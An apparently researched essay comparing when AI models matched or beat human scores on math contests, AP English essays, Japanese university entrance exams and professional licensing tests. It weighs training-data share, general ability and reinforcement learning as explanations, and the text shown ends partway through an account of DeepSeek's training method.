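Google's AI earned a silver medal in 2024, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. That result does not show when general-purpose models reached that level, because Google had built the system for mathematics and people had to translate the problems for it.

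In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that worked in ordinary language. Willison reports that both scored 35 points, solving the first five problems and missing the sixth. The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI announced its own. According to Dawn (2025), five students earned full marks, so the best contestants still outscored the models.

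Both were experimental versions that the public could not use. OpenAI's models also produced its gold-level results in informatics, so they were not built for a single contest. General models therefore reached gold level in mathematics and programming in the same summer.

A year later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each reported full marks at the 2026 olympiad. Xiaohongshu said no language model had done this before under the official judging process, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports. No model could have beaten those seven, because the maximum score is 42, whereas programming contests left room to outscore the best people. This difference makes it hard to say whether models overtook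 the best people in programming before they did so in mathematics.

Despite this, the order has clearly reversed since 2023. Codeforces and the AMC 10 were at the bottom of OpenAI's table, below law, history and biology. Models now match or outscore the best people on new programming and mathematics problems that require complete solutions. In law, the best model in the Indian study still scored below the top human candidate on written papers.

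School contests can no longer measure further progress in mathematics, and models are approaching the maximum score on harder benchmarks too. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that professional mathematicians wrote to test AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) reports that models had reached 94% on it by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% for the end of that year.

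AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Terence Tao, July 2026) discusses an AI-found example showing that a long-standing conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge guided the approach, and a computer checked every step, as *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) confirmed. These problems have no human score for comparison because nobody had solved them before.

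## Literary analysis and other humanities essays

In OpenAI's March 2023 table, GPT-4 scored 2 out of 5 on both AP English exams, no better than GPT-3.5. These results were near the bottom of the table, along with those for contest programming and mathematics. The two English scores are the main reason to think that models were late to reach human level in writing about literature. But GPT-4 did very well on essays in other humanities subjects, and it fell short on the two English exams in different ways.

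### The marks behind the two English scores

OpenAI published separate results for the multiple-choice and free-response parts of GPT-4's exams.

| Exam | Multiple choice | Free response |
|---|---|---|
| AP English Literature | 73% | 39% |
| AP English Language | 53% | 53% |
| AP US History | 96% | 95% |
| AP World History | 95% | 91% |
| AP US Government | 89% | 82% |
| AP Art History | 81% | 100% |
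| GRE Writing | none | 67% |

The history percentages correspond to 21 of 22 marks in US history and 20 of 22 in world history. Each history paper has 9 marks for short answers and 13 for two essays, so GPT-4 earned at least 12 of the 13 essay marks in US history and at least 11 in world history. It could already write an argued essay that used evidence well enough to satisfy OpenAI's graders.

Art history is closer to literature, because some of its questions ask candidates to interpret a work. GPT-4 got full marks on all six. However, OpenAI replaced the pictures with written descriptions, which gave the model some help because whoever wrote them had already chosen which features to mention.

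In AP English Literature, candidates write about a poem, a passage of fiction, and a novel or play of their choice. Each essay is worth 6 points, and GPT-4 earned 7 of the 18 available. It did much better on the multiple-choice questions, answering 40 of 55 correctly.

AP English Language is mostly about non-fiction and how writers persuade their readers. GPT-4 earned 9.5 of the 18 essay marks but got only 24 of 45 multiple-choice questions right, so trouble with writing essays can't fully explain its low score. A second run got 23 right, and the base model, before any fine-tuning, got 25, so the multiple-choice result wasn't just one unlucky run.

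GPT-4 generally did well on questions about a passage, scoring 90% on the reading part of the SAT and 97.5% on the verbal part of the GRE. Many AP Language questions are about style, asking what a writer's choices are meant to achieve. According to College Board's *AP English Language and Composition*, a summary of the 2021 results, about 8% of students answered all or most of the style questions correctly, while 35% got virtually all of those on reasoning and organisation. GPT-4 may also have lost the most marks on style, but OpenAI did not break its answers down by skill.

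The essay rubric penalises a similar weakness. College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition Scoring Rubrics* (2019) gives one mark for a thesis that offers a defensible interpretation of the poem, but none if the thesis only restates the question. It gives up to four more marks for evidence and commentary, and none of these go to an essay that only repeats the information provided. If all three of GPT-4's literature essays earned the thesis mark, they averaged only 1.3 of the other five marks. That would fit fluent essays that describe a text without explaining how it works, though OpenAI published neither the essays nor the graders' comments.

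### GPT-4's essays compared with students'

OpenAI probably ranked GPT-4 too low in Literature, because College Board made the exam's grade boundaries more generous in 2022. The share of students scoring 3 or higher rose from 43.8% in 2021 (Miller, *Chief Reader Report on Student Responses*) to 77.9% in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2024).

The marks for individual essays don't depend on those boundaries, so they allow a better comparison. College Board's *AP English Literature and Composition Scoring Statistics* (2023) reports student averages of 3.48, 3.40 and 3.26 out of 6 on one set of literature essays. These total 10.1 out of 18, about three marks more than GPT-4 scored. For three language essays, College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Scoring Statistics* (2025) gives average marks that total 10.4, less than a mark above GPT-4's 9.5.

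These averages can be converted to rough percentiles, which depend on how strongly students' three marks are correlated. If the marks were uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the literature total would be about 2.5 marks, and GPT-4 would be at about the 10th percentile on a normal curve. If they were perfectly correlated, the standard deviation would be 4.3 marks, and GPT-4 would be at the 23rd percentile. The same calculation puts GPT-4 between the 34th and 41st percentiles for the language essays.

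The percentiles are only approximate, because the students answered questions from other years and College Board's own readers marked their answers. GPT-4 scored a 2 in both language and literature, but the percentiles place its language essays a little below the typical student's and its literature essays well below.

The claim that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 is less certain. Each AP score covers a wide range of marks, and OpenAI published no essay marks for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have written better essays without raising its exam score to a 3.

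### How OpenAI produced and graded the essays

OpenAI put much less work into the essays than into the multiple-choice questions because human grading takes so long. It did not try different prompts and ran each question once. The essays came from an unfinished version of GPT-4 dated 23 February 2023. One or two contractors with experience marking such essays graded them. The half mark in English Language suggests that two people graded at least one of those essays and OpenAI averaged their marks, since AP readers give whole marks. OpenAI does not report how closely its graders agreed or whether they knew that a model had written the essays.

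OpenAI began the prompt with a top-scoring sample essay to stop GPT-4 from giving "an unnaturally terse reply". The sample came from the GRE's issue task, which asks for an opinion on a general statement and provides no text to analyse. It is a reasonable example for an argument essay but a poor one for an essay on a poem. A model that imitated it might write a well-organised discussion of the poem's theme and hardly mention its language.

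The same sample essay preceded the history questions, on which GPT-4 scored over 90%. The prompt therefore can't explain the gap unless it lowered scores much more in literature than in history, which is possible but untested.

The small number of essays matters more, because each essay mark is worth about three percentage points of the total score. Essays count for 55% of an AP English score and multiple-choice questions for 45%, so GPT-4's weighted total was about 54% in Literature and 53% in Language. One more mark on each essay would have added about nine points, which could easily have changed the grade, since only five grades cover the whole scale.

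GRE Writing has similar problems. OpenAI used two essay questions from a commercial preparation book, and both models scored 4 out of 6, at the 54th percentile. That would mean GPT-3.5 had already reached the median in general argumentative writing, but GRE essay scores go up in half marks, and half a mark less would probably have put both models below it.

### What a fair retest would change

A retest should use AP questions from after the model's training data cut-off and a prompt that explains the rubric or includes a good essay from the same exam. It should also collect many essays for each question. OpenAI's two AP English results are based on six essays. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), which gives an idea of the usual scale of such research, tested GPT-4 as a grader on 1,581 responses to 14 writing tasks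 from the GRE and two other testing programmes. Trained people had already scored all the responses.

The graders should be experienced AP readers who mark the model's essays mixed in with students' essays, without knowing which are which. They should also re-mark GPT-4's 2023 essays. Otherwise, a higher AP score for a newer model might only reflect new grade boundaries. College Board has since changed how it sets the boundaries in English Language as well. For the 2025 exam, it had 773 professors at 524 colleges compare its difficulty with that of their own finals.

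A better prompt and more essays might raise GPT-4's literature result, perhaps to a 3. They would be less likely to change its multiple-choice result in English Language, because OpenAI had already tuned the method on a separate exam and the result hardly varied between runs.

### Later AP English results and the o1 comparison

Later models have taken AP English exams, but their results are hard to compare with GPT-4's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), from Meta, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on one official practice exam per AP subject. It reports the percentage of correct answers rather than scores from 1 to 5. That measure suits questions with a definite answer, but it can't replace marking essays against a rubric. The paper's GRE results cover the verbal and quantitative sections, not writing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 167 out of 170 on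 the verbal section, leaving almost no room to measure further improvement on reading questions of that kind.

OpenAI included both AP English exams in a chart when it announced o1 in September 2024. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI o1 and o1-mini arrive as AIs that handle STEM questions better* describes the models' English results as "at or below the C-grade level". It puts their results on AP Calculus, AP Chemistry, AP Physics 2, the LSAT and the SAT's reading and writing test at around 80% or higher.

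English scores therefore still lagged behind those on the other exams in the first generation of reasoning models. The description is too vague to show whether o1 had improved on GPT-4, because any score below about 80% would fit it, including GPT-4's 53% or 54%. Notebookcheck attributes the weak English results to tuning for science and mathematics questions, but a chart of scores can't establish the cause.

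OpenAI also had human trainers compare anonymised answers that o1-preview and GPT-4o gave to difficult, open-ended prompts. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, programming and mathematics, but not in some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* identifies personal writing as the category in which they preferred GPT-4o.

This comparison is useful because the trainers did not know which model they were reading, and every category compared the same two models. Training o1-preview to reason helped far more in some kinds of work than in others. But personal writing differs from literary analysis, and the trainers may not have been good judges of either. The comparison also included no human answers, so it can't show whether either model wrote as well as a person.

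### The Tokyo and Kyoto entrance exams of 2026

The University of Tokyo's entrance exam provides more recent evidence on humanities essays and sets a much higher human standard. Applicants take a national test and then the university's own papers, which require written answers. LifePrompt, a Japanese AI company, gave the 2026 exams to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking. Teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of preparatory schools, graded the written answers, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026). LifePrompt also tested the model on Kyoto University's exams. The Kyoto scores below are from Gizchina's *ChatGPT Just Outscored Every Human at Tokyo and Kyoto University Entrance Exams* (2026).

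| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Best human score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, science | 503 | 453 | 11% |
| Tokyo, humanities | 452 | 434 | 4% |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 | 7% |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 | 5% |

At both universities, the model's lead was smaller on the humanities or law exam than on the scientific one. Gizchina writes that GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 all beat every human applicant, but the details it gives for Claude show only that it passed. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* names only OpenAI's and Google's models as having beaten the top score on Tokyo's hardest science track.

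Essays were the weakest part. Gizchina reports scores of 25% on world history essays and 90% in English. World history is worth 60 of the 550 points on Tokyo's humanities exam. If the 25% applied to the whole world history paper, that paper would account for 45 of the 98 points that GPT-5.2 lost. So a model can outscore every applicant overall and still write poor history essays. LifePrompt's Satoshi Endo said that AI could not yet handle Japanese-language information well enough for essay writing.

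A second company, Nagase, which runs the Toshin preparatory schools, independently tested models on the same exam. It describes its method in *2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026). Nagase gave the university's own exam papers to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 on 25 and 26 February, immediately after the applicants had finished, so the models could not have seen the questions or published answers. Toshin's teachers wrote reference answers and a marking scheme the same day, and gave partial credit.

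All three models scored above 80% on both the humanities and the science papers, and Claude came close to 90%. Applicants usually need about 60%, including the national test, to be admitted. All three models got full marks on the mathematics paper for humanities applicants.

Nagase found the models' essays weaker in Japanese history. The questions supply historical sources, and a good answer restates what those sources show in historians' terms. The models tended only to summarise the sources. A literature essay similarly loses marks under the AP rubric when it repeats a poem's content instead of interpreting it.

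These results complicate the contrast between history and literature in GPT-4's scores. American history essays were among its best work in 2023, but much stronger models had trouble with Japanese ones three years later. Language may be part of the reason, as Endo suggested. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that Japanese was also ChatGPT's worst subject on the national test in January 2026, at 90% compared with 97% across 15 subjects. That score is still too high to suggest that the model couldn't read Japanese.

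The exams also reward different things. AP history essays earn separate marks for elements such as a thesis, historical context and evidence, while Tokyo's questions require a short answer that selects the right facts and connects them correctly. History essays therefore vary widely in difficulty, and the models are weak at interpretation under tight constraints as much as at literature.

The margin in the humanities is also less certain than the one in science. The university graded the applicants, while Kawaijuku's teachers graded the model. Japanese, history and geography together carry 240 points on the humanities exam. If Kawaijuku's teachers gave the model a tenth of those points more than the university would have, those 24 points would exceed GPT-5.2's lead of 18. They may equally have been stricter, in which case the lead was larger.

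Reports also differ on when models last failed. Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams* says ChatGPT failed all the Tokyo exams in 2024. Asia News Network quotes a LifePrompt official who said ChatGPT was not within range of passing "last year", and gives its previous mathematics score as 38 out of 120. GPT-5.2 scored the full 120, adding 82 points to the science total from mathematics alone, so the rise from failure to first place is poor evidence of progress in essays.

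### Whether graders can date a crossing

Essay marks vary with the grader, and the variation is large compared with the differences between candidates. Suppose a grader's mark for an AP essay is typically off by one point, at random. The total for three essays will then typically be off by about 1.7 points. If students' totals have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, a writer at the exact median could easily score anywhere from the 31st to the 69th percentile. With 30 essays, that range shrinks to roughly the 44th to the 56th.

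Adding graders helps correct for one who is consistently harsh or generous, but adding essays doesn't. It also helps to have each grader mark human and model answers together, because a harsh grader then lowers both sets of scores. In Juvekar and colleagues' study of Indian law exams, the five lawyers who graded blind disagreed a great deal about how good the answers were, but not about which candidate was best.

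The University of Maryland law professors who graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students could also compare its answers with human ones. In *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, Blair-Stanek and Tobin (2026) recall that there were "clear, fixable explanations" for two of o3's lowest grades. Yet the ABA Journal reported that GPT-5.5, the next year's model, did no better. Letter grades may be too coarse to show a modest gain, especially for a model that already gets some A+ grades. Programming contest scores were still rising quickly over the same year.

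Essay scores can therefore still be dated when graders disagree, but doing so takes more essays and more graders. The best-known results on literary analysis come from weaker designs. OpenAI's AP English scores rest on six essays, each with one or two graders, and its blind comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o included no human writers. GPT-4's literature essays were probably below the median student's in March 2023. Neither the o1 chart nor the totals from Tokyo and Kyoto show when a later model passed that median.

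## Does the amount of training text on a subject explain the order?

If a subject's share of the training data explains the order, models should have reached human-level scores first in the subjects with the most training text. OpenAI has not published a breakdown of any model's training text by subject, so any test has to use a proxy. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues gave shares by source. About 60% of the training mixture came from a filtered crawl of the web, 22% from pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books, and 3% from English Wikipedia. These figures don't show how much of the text was about law or chemistry, and OpenAI disclosed nothing comparable for GPT-4.

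### A ranking from The Pile

One candidate for estimating the amount of training text on each subject is *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), a public collection of English text assembled from 22 sources to train language models. The paper gives the size of every source, and several sources cover mostly one subject. PubMed Central, for example, contains biomedical papers, and FreeLaw contains opinions from US federal and state courts.

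The table adds up the sources for five subjects. Because the collection repeats some sources, the table shows each subject's share of the text as a model would see it in training and its share of the files before repetition. The last column shows which model first reached the level of a typical human candidate or contestant.

| Subject | Sources counted | Share in training | Share of files | Typical human level |
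|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Biomedical papers and abstracts | 17.5% | 13.3% | GPT-4 |
| Literature | Three collections of books | 15.0% | 14.3% | No dated crossing |
| Mathematics | Scientific preprints, generated problems | 10.2% | 7.8% | o1 models at the latest (contests) |
| Programming | Code from GitHub | 7.6% | 11.5% | o1-preview (contests) |
| Law | Court opinions | 6.1% | 6.2% | GPT-4 |

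Ranking the five subjects by amount of training text correctly puts medicine ahead of contest mathematics and contest programming, but it badly misplaces law and literature. Models reached human-level scores early in law, which has the least text of the five, and late, if at all, in literature, which has nearly the most.

A rank correlation is 1 if the subjects with more text always came earlier, −1 if they always came later, and around 0 if there is no relation. With medicine and law counted as tied for first, the two kinds of contest as tied for third, and literature as last, the correlation is −0.16 by share in training and −0.53 by share of files. Without literature, it is exactly 0 on either measure.

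Five subjects can't prove much in either direction. Of their 120 possible orders, one matches the ranking exactly and four differ from it only by a swap of two neighbours, so a fit at least that close would occur by chance about 4% of the time. A correlation near zero is even less informative. Still, a simple ranking by volume of training text gives no support to the data-share explanation.

The failures are partly due to the kind of text. The largest collection of books mixes fiction and non-fiction, and a model could be trained on thousands of novels but few examples of the close analysis that AP English graders reward. Most code on GitHub is also unlike contest solutions, and AlphaCode needed further training on past contests as well as public code. Counting only literary criticism and contest solutions, which make up much smaller shares of the training text, would fit the late dates better.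 But it would also make the data-share explanation harder to refute, because one can always define the relevant text narrowly enough to match a low score.

The Pile's division into sources also doesn't show how much text it has on some of the subjects where models succeeded earliest. GPT-3.5 already had the highest possible AP score in psychology and art history, but neither subject has its own source in the collection. Text on them is scattered across the web pages, books and encyclopedia articles.

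Finally, the collection may not closely resemble the text used to train the GPT models. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was poor at predicting text from many of the collection's sources, including academic writing. They attributed such weaknesses to differences between the collection and GPT-3's training text, which consisted of web pages and books and included no specially gathered code. Medicine's first place in the ranking depends on academic papers that may have been scarce in GPT-3's training text.

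### Web text sorted by topic

Most training text now comes from crawling the web, so sorting web pages by subject would give a better estimate of how much training text each subject has. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. They applied it to a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

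The topics fit web pages better than they fit exams. Some, such as Fashion & Beauty and Home & Hobbies, match none of the exams that models took. Science & Technology includes mathematics, so a single share of the training text would have to explain why GPT-4 reached the median on AP Chemistry but did no better than guessing on the AMC 10. Only a few topics correspond to a professional or school exam, so a ranking based on them would have the same weakness as the one from The Pile.

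The classification is more useful for experiments, because researchers can change the shares and measure the effect. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would best prepare a model for MMLU and for HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The mixture predicted for MMLU contained much more science and technology, and more history and health, than the ordinary web.

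They then trained models with a billion parameters on mixtures designed for both benchmarks:

| Training text | MMLU | School science, easy | School science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web mixture | 30.3% | 62.2% | 34.0% |
| New topic shares | 31.4% | 70.3% | 40.6% |
| New format shares | 31.7% | 65.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 32.7% | 69.7% | 38.8% |

Changing only the mix of topics raised the two school science scores by 7 to 8 points, which is good evidence that the share of text on each topic matters. MMLU scores rose by only about one point, but models this small score barely above the 25% expected from guessing on that test, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-4.

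On MMLU, changing the formats helped slightly more than changing the topics. The kind of text on a subject therefore matters as well as the amount. For example, an explanation written for students may teach a model more than a news report on the same topic. A filter that keeps pages of educational value raised the MMLU score to 34.3%, more than any of the new mixtures did.

### How often a fact appears

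Much of the data-share explanation's appeal comes from studies of single facts and numbers, where the evidence is considerably stronger. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested models on simple arithmetic and unit conversions. The models were trained on The Pile, a publicly searchable dataset, so the researchers could count how often the numbers in each question appeared in the training text. In some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of terms than for the least frequent tenth. Multiplication follows the same rule whatever the numbers are, so a model that had fully learned the rule should not show such a gap.

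Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer. If the question is where Dante was born, a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. Because well-documented facts might be easier, the researchers also retrained a model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell. This is strong evidence that repetition in the training text helps a model learn a fact.

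The finding fits the results on the three sommelier exams, where GPT-4's scores dropped much less than GPT-3.5's as the level rose. Larger models need fewer repetitions to learn a fact, which would explain the difference.

But how often a fact appears depends on more than its subject's share of the text. A small subject can have a short syllabus that every textbook repeats. AP Art History, for instance, is built around a set list of 250 works, many of them among the most discussed in the world. Law has an enormous literature, but much of it concerns particular cases and jurisdictions, so any single rule may appear rarely. The amount of text per examinable fact would be a better predictor than total text, though nobody has measured it for the exams in OpenAI's table.

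Frequency also can't help much where the exam doesn't test facts, as in contest programming.

### Adding text on one subject

A more direct test is to give a model extra text on a subject in which it is weak. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with law in 2020. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model with only 125 million parameters, on about 2,000 additional questions in the style of the bar exam, and it got 32.8% of MMLU's professional law questions right. When they continued its pretraining on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases before training it on the same questions, it got 36.1%.

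A gain of 3.3 points is small for so much legal text, and the researchers concluded that more high-quality text on a subject may not be enough. But their model was more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 and may have been too small to benefit from the text. Case summaries also record what courts decided, while exam candidates must apply rules to invented facts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the data-share explanation for large models, especially since DeepMind's larger models later improved considerably in law with more general pretraining.

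A licensing exam for nuclear reactor operators provides a newer and more favourable test. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this exam on engineering fundamentals until 2021, with 50 four-option questions per paper and a pass mark of 80%. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, gave 14 of these papers to Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. To address its lack of specialist knowledge, they tried searching government handbooks for relevant passages to add to the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 3,577 other questions from the official question banks, and combining the two. The fine-tuning questions came with explanations written by a stronger model.

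| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 51.9% | 0 of 14 |
| With handbook passages | 62.3–64.6% | 0 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned | 75.6% | 4 of 14 |
| Fine-tuned, with handbook passages | 77.6–79.8% | 5 to 8 of 14 |

Hwang and colleagues argue that the unmodified model did poorly partly because reactor operation is mostly documented in regulatory filings, manuals and company procedures that are proprietary or hard to find. The results are consistent with that. Handbook passages raised the unmodified model's score by 10 to 13 points but the fine-tuned model's score by only 2 to 4, which suggests that fine-tuning had already supplied much of the same knowledge.

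Fine-tuning added almost 24 points, twice as much as the handbooks did, but it is unclear how much of that gain came from learning what reactors do, because fine-tuning also taught the model how to answer this type of question. The papers also draw most of their questions from the same banks. The researchers removed exact copies from the training set, but reworded versions could remain.

The unmodified model's score is also odd, because the model correctly answered 71.3% of the questions with figures but only 47.2% of those without. The two groups cover different topics, but scarce training text does not obviously explain such a gap, so the score may understate the model's knowledge.

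The model may also have failed for simpler reasons. It is small by current standards, and 80% is a high pass mark. A score of 65% would have been enough on many other licensing exams. Without results from a leading model, the reactor exam can't show that scarce text delayed the whole generation of models.

### Medicine and law in Korea

Korean licensing exams allow a broader comparison, because the same models took exams in many professions. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO*, collected 2,822 multiple-choice questions for 14 national licences and applied the official pass rules. Many models passed most of the medical exams, while most models failed those in law, tax and accounting. Among the strongest models, the scores were:

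| Exam | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 94.7% | 92.7% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Herb pharmacist | 92.6% | 94.7% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| Public accountant | 66.8% | 66.8% | 75.5% | 78.9% |
| Lawyer | 50.0% | 38.0% | 49.3% | 56.0% |
| Judicial scrivener | 47.5% | 45.5% | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Licences passed | 10 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 12 of 14 |

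(A judicial scrivener prepares legal documents and registrations.) Every model in the table has a gap of more than 36 points between its scores on the physician and lawyer exams. GPT-4 had passed the U.S. exams for both professions two years earlier.

Medicine is much the same everywhere, but law varies by country. A model can learn the treatment of pneumonia from English text and use it in a Korean exam, but it can't learn Korean company law from American court opinions. Hong and colleagues checked this by comparing models' scores on Korean exams with their scores on MMLU questions translated into Korean. In medicine, four models did about as well on the Korean exams as on the translated questions. In law, they did much worse on the Korean exams. Since all the questions were in Korean, the language can't be the main obstacle.

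This result supports a refined version of the data-share explanation, in which scores depend on how much training text covers the rules being tested. Korean law is a small part of all legal text. This version would also explain why a ranking by broad subject fails, since the court opinions in The Pile and the Uniform Bar Exam are both American.

Even the refined version does not easily explain the herbal medicine scores. Korean herbal pharmacy must be a tiny fraction of any training collection, yet all four models scored above 90%. Some of the material probably overlaps with Chinese medicine and ordinary pharmacology, which would increase the amount of relevant text. Another possible explanation is that herbal pharmacy exams test knowledge of facts, while law exams require candidates to apply several rules at once.

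The pass rules exaggerate the difference between the professions. Most of the licences require an average of 60% and at least 40% in every subject, so one weak subject is enough to fail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 78.9% on the accountancy exam and still failed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored almost 90% on the pharmacist exam but failed because of its section on law. The rules also affect the ranking of models, since o1 had a slightly higher average score than Claude but passed two fewer licences. Scores are more useful than passes for judging the effect of training text, and by that measure models still did far worse in law than in medicine.

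The amount of pretraining text on Korean tax, however, can't explain DeepSeek's gains on the accounting exams. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained model as its earlier V3, so the two share their pretraining text. R1 scored 66.8% on the accountancy exam, up about 17 points from V3's 50.0%, and 60.5% on the tax accountant exam, up about 18 points from 42.4%. The gains were much smaller on the judicial scrivener and lawyer exams, at about 7 and 2 points, as one would expect if those exams depend more on knowing Korean rules.

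### Construction managers and software testers

If scarce text holds models back, they should also do poorly on exams for occupations that few people write about, and construction management seems to be one. In *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 689 multiple-choice questions from the official study guides for four American certifications. GPT-4o answered 82% correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 83%. Two of the exams commonly use a pass mark of 70%, and the other two have no fixed mark. Only 34% of human candidates passed one of the exams with a 70% mark in spring 2024.

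Neither model had any extra training or solved examples, and the study guides are not publicly available, so the models are less likely to have memorized the questions. This is a real but moderate problem for the data-share explanation. Contracts, safety rules, scheduling and cost control are common topics in public documents and in other professions' textbooks, so even a narrow occupation's syllabus can consist largely of widely discussed material.

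Both models scored about 9 points higher on one-step questions than on multi-step ones. The steps can involve calculation or combining information from several places, so the gap may reflect the work required more than the topic.

Software testing exams let us follow progress within a single occupation. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 30 public sample exams from an international certification body, with a pass mark of 65%. Only Gemini 3 Flash and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 passed all 30.

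From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score on an advanced exam for test analysts rose from 52.6% to 95.1%, but the score on an exam for people who test gambling software rose only from 57.5% to 64.2%. Gambling software is a small, heavily regulated field with its own technical standards, so scarce training text is a plausible reason for the smaller gain.

The amount of training text is not the only possible explanation for the scores on the gambling exam. The exam has only 40 questions, so a score near 60% has a standard error of almost 8 points. Some models' scores look erratic. One version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored 72.5%, while a version more than twice its size scored 55%. Some questions may also be badly written, and learning more about the subject wouldn't help a model match a wrong or ambiguous answer key. Models did well on an exam in another specialised field, automotive software, where GPT-4o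 scored 87.5% and GPT-5 scored 93.3%.

The large gain on the test analyst exam is even harder to attribute to training text. The later GPT-5.2 scored only 64.1% on the same exam, though it was probably trained on at least as much text about test analysis as GPT-5. It may have answered without reasoning at length, since Ul Haq and Cabot asked every model to reply with just the chosen option. More than half of the exam's questions require candidates to apply or analyse their knowledge, and none test simple recall.

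### Scores that rise together

The strongest alternative to the data-share explanation is that models improve at nearly everything at once. Chinchilla beat its predecessor in nearly all of MMLU's 57 subjects, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of OpenAI's exams. If one general ability drives all the scores, differences in the amount of training text per subject may explain little.

Factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, identifies a small number of hidden quantities that together predict the scores on many tests. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, applied it to public leaderboard results for 1,232 models and found that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores. That figure is probably too high for the leading models, because many entries on such leaderboards are modified copies of the same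 few models, and this leaderboard had only a few tests.

*Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found instead that three factors described the scores better than one: reasoning, comprehension, and the basic ability to predict text. Even with three factors, scores in different subjects are much less independent than a list of 57 subjects would suggest.

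The Korean results show the same pattern in professional exams. Hong and colleagues' main comparison has 32 entries, counting some models twice, with and without reasoning. Entries that scored higher in law also tended to score higher in medicine, with a correlation of about 0.87 between their averages on the four law exams and the five medical ones. But all 32 did better in medicine than in law, by 31 points on average.

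The correlation concerns which models are better, while the order of crossings depends on which exams are harder for all of them. Suppose that every exam has a fixed difficulty, and a model reaches the human bar once its general ability exceeds that difficulty. Rising ability then determines when models reach each bar, and the difficulties determine the order. General ability can explain why models reached the human bar on so many exams between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even without any increase in the share of training text on each subject. It can't explain why psychology came before chemistry, or why Korean law came after Korean medicine. The amount of training text on a subject may affect how difficult an exam is, along with the number of steps a question takes and the kind of answer it requires.

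If this simple picture were right, the order of difficulty would also never change, but it did. Contest programming was among the hardest tests for GPT-4, yet o1-preview made its largest gain over GPT-4o there, while human judges still preferred GPT-4o's personal writing. Neither a single general ability nor the amount of text on each subject would produce such uneven gains, so they more likely came from what OpenAI changed after pretraining.

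## Does automatic checking explain the order?

The biggest known change to OpenAI's training after pretraining was reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which arrived with o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes in detail the Chinese company DeepSeek's method for such training.

### How a model learns from hidden tests

DeepSeek's simplest reasoning model, R1-Zero, started from a model that had only been pretrained. At each training step, it wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program scored them.

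The Codeforces problem Backspace asks whether typing one string, with backspaces in place of some letters, can produce another. The model makes 16 attempts, each a chain of thought followed by a program. The training software runs each program on tests the model can't see. A program that tries every combination runs out of time on long strings and fails, while one that works backwards from the end passes.

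Suppose that 4 of the 16 programs pass and earn a reward of 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The algorithm compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

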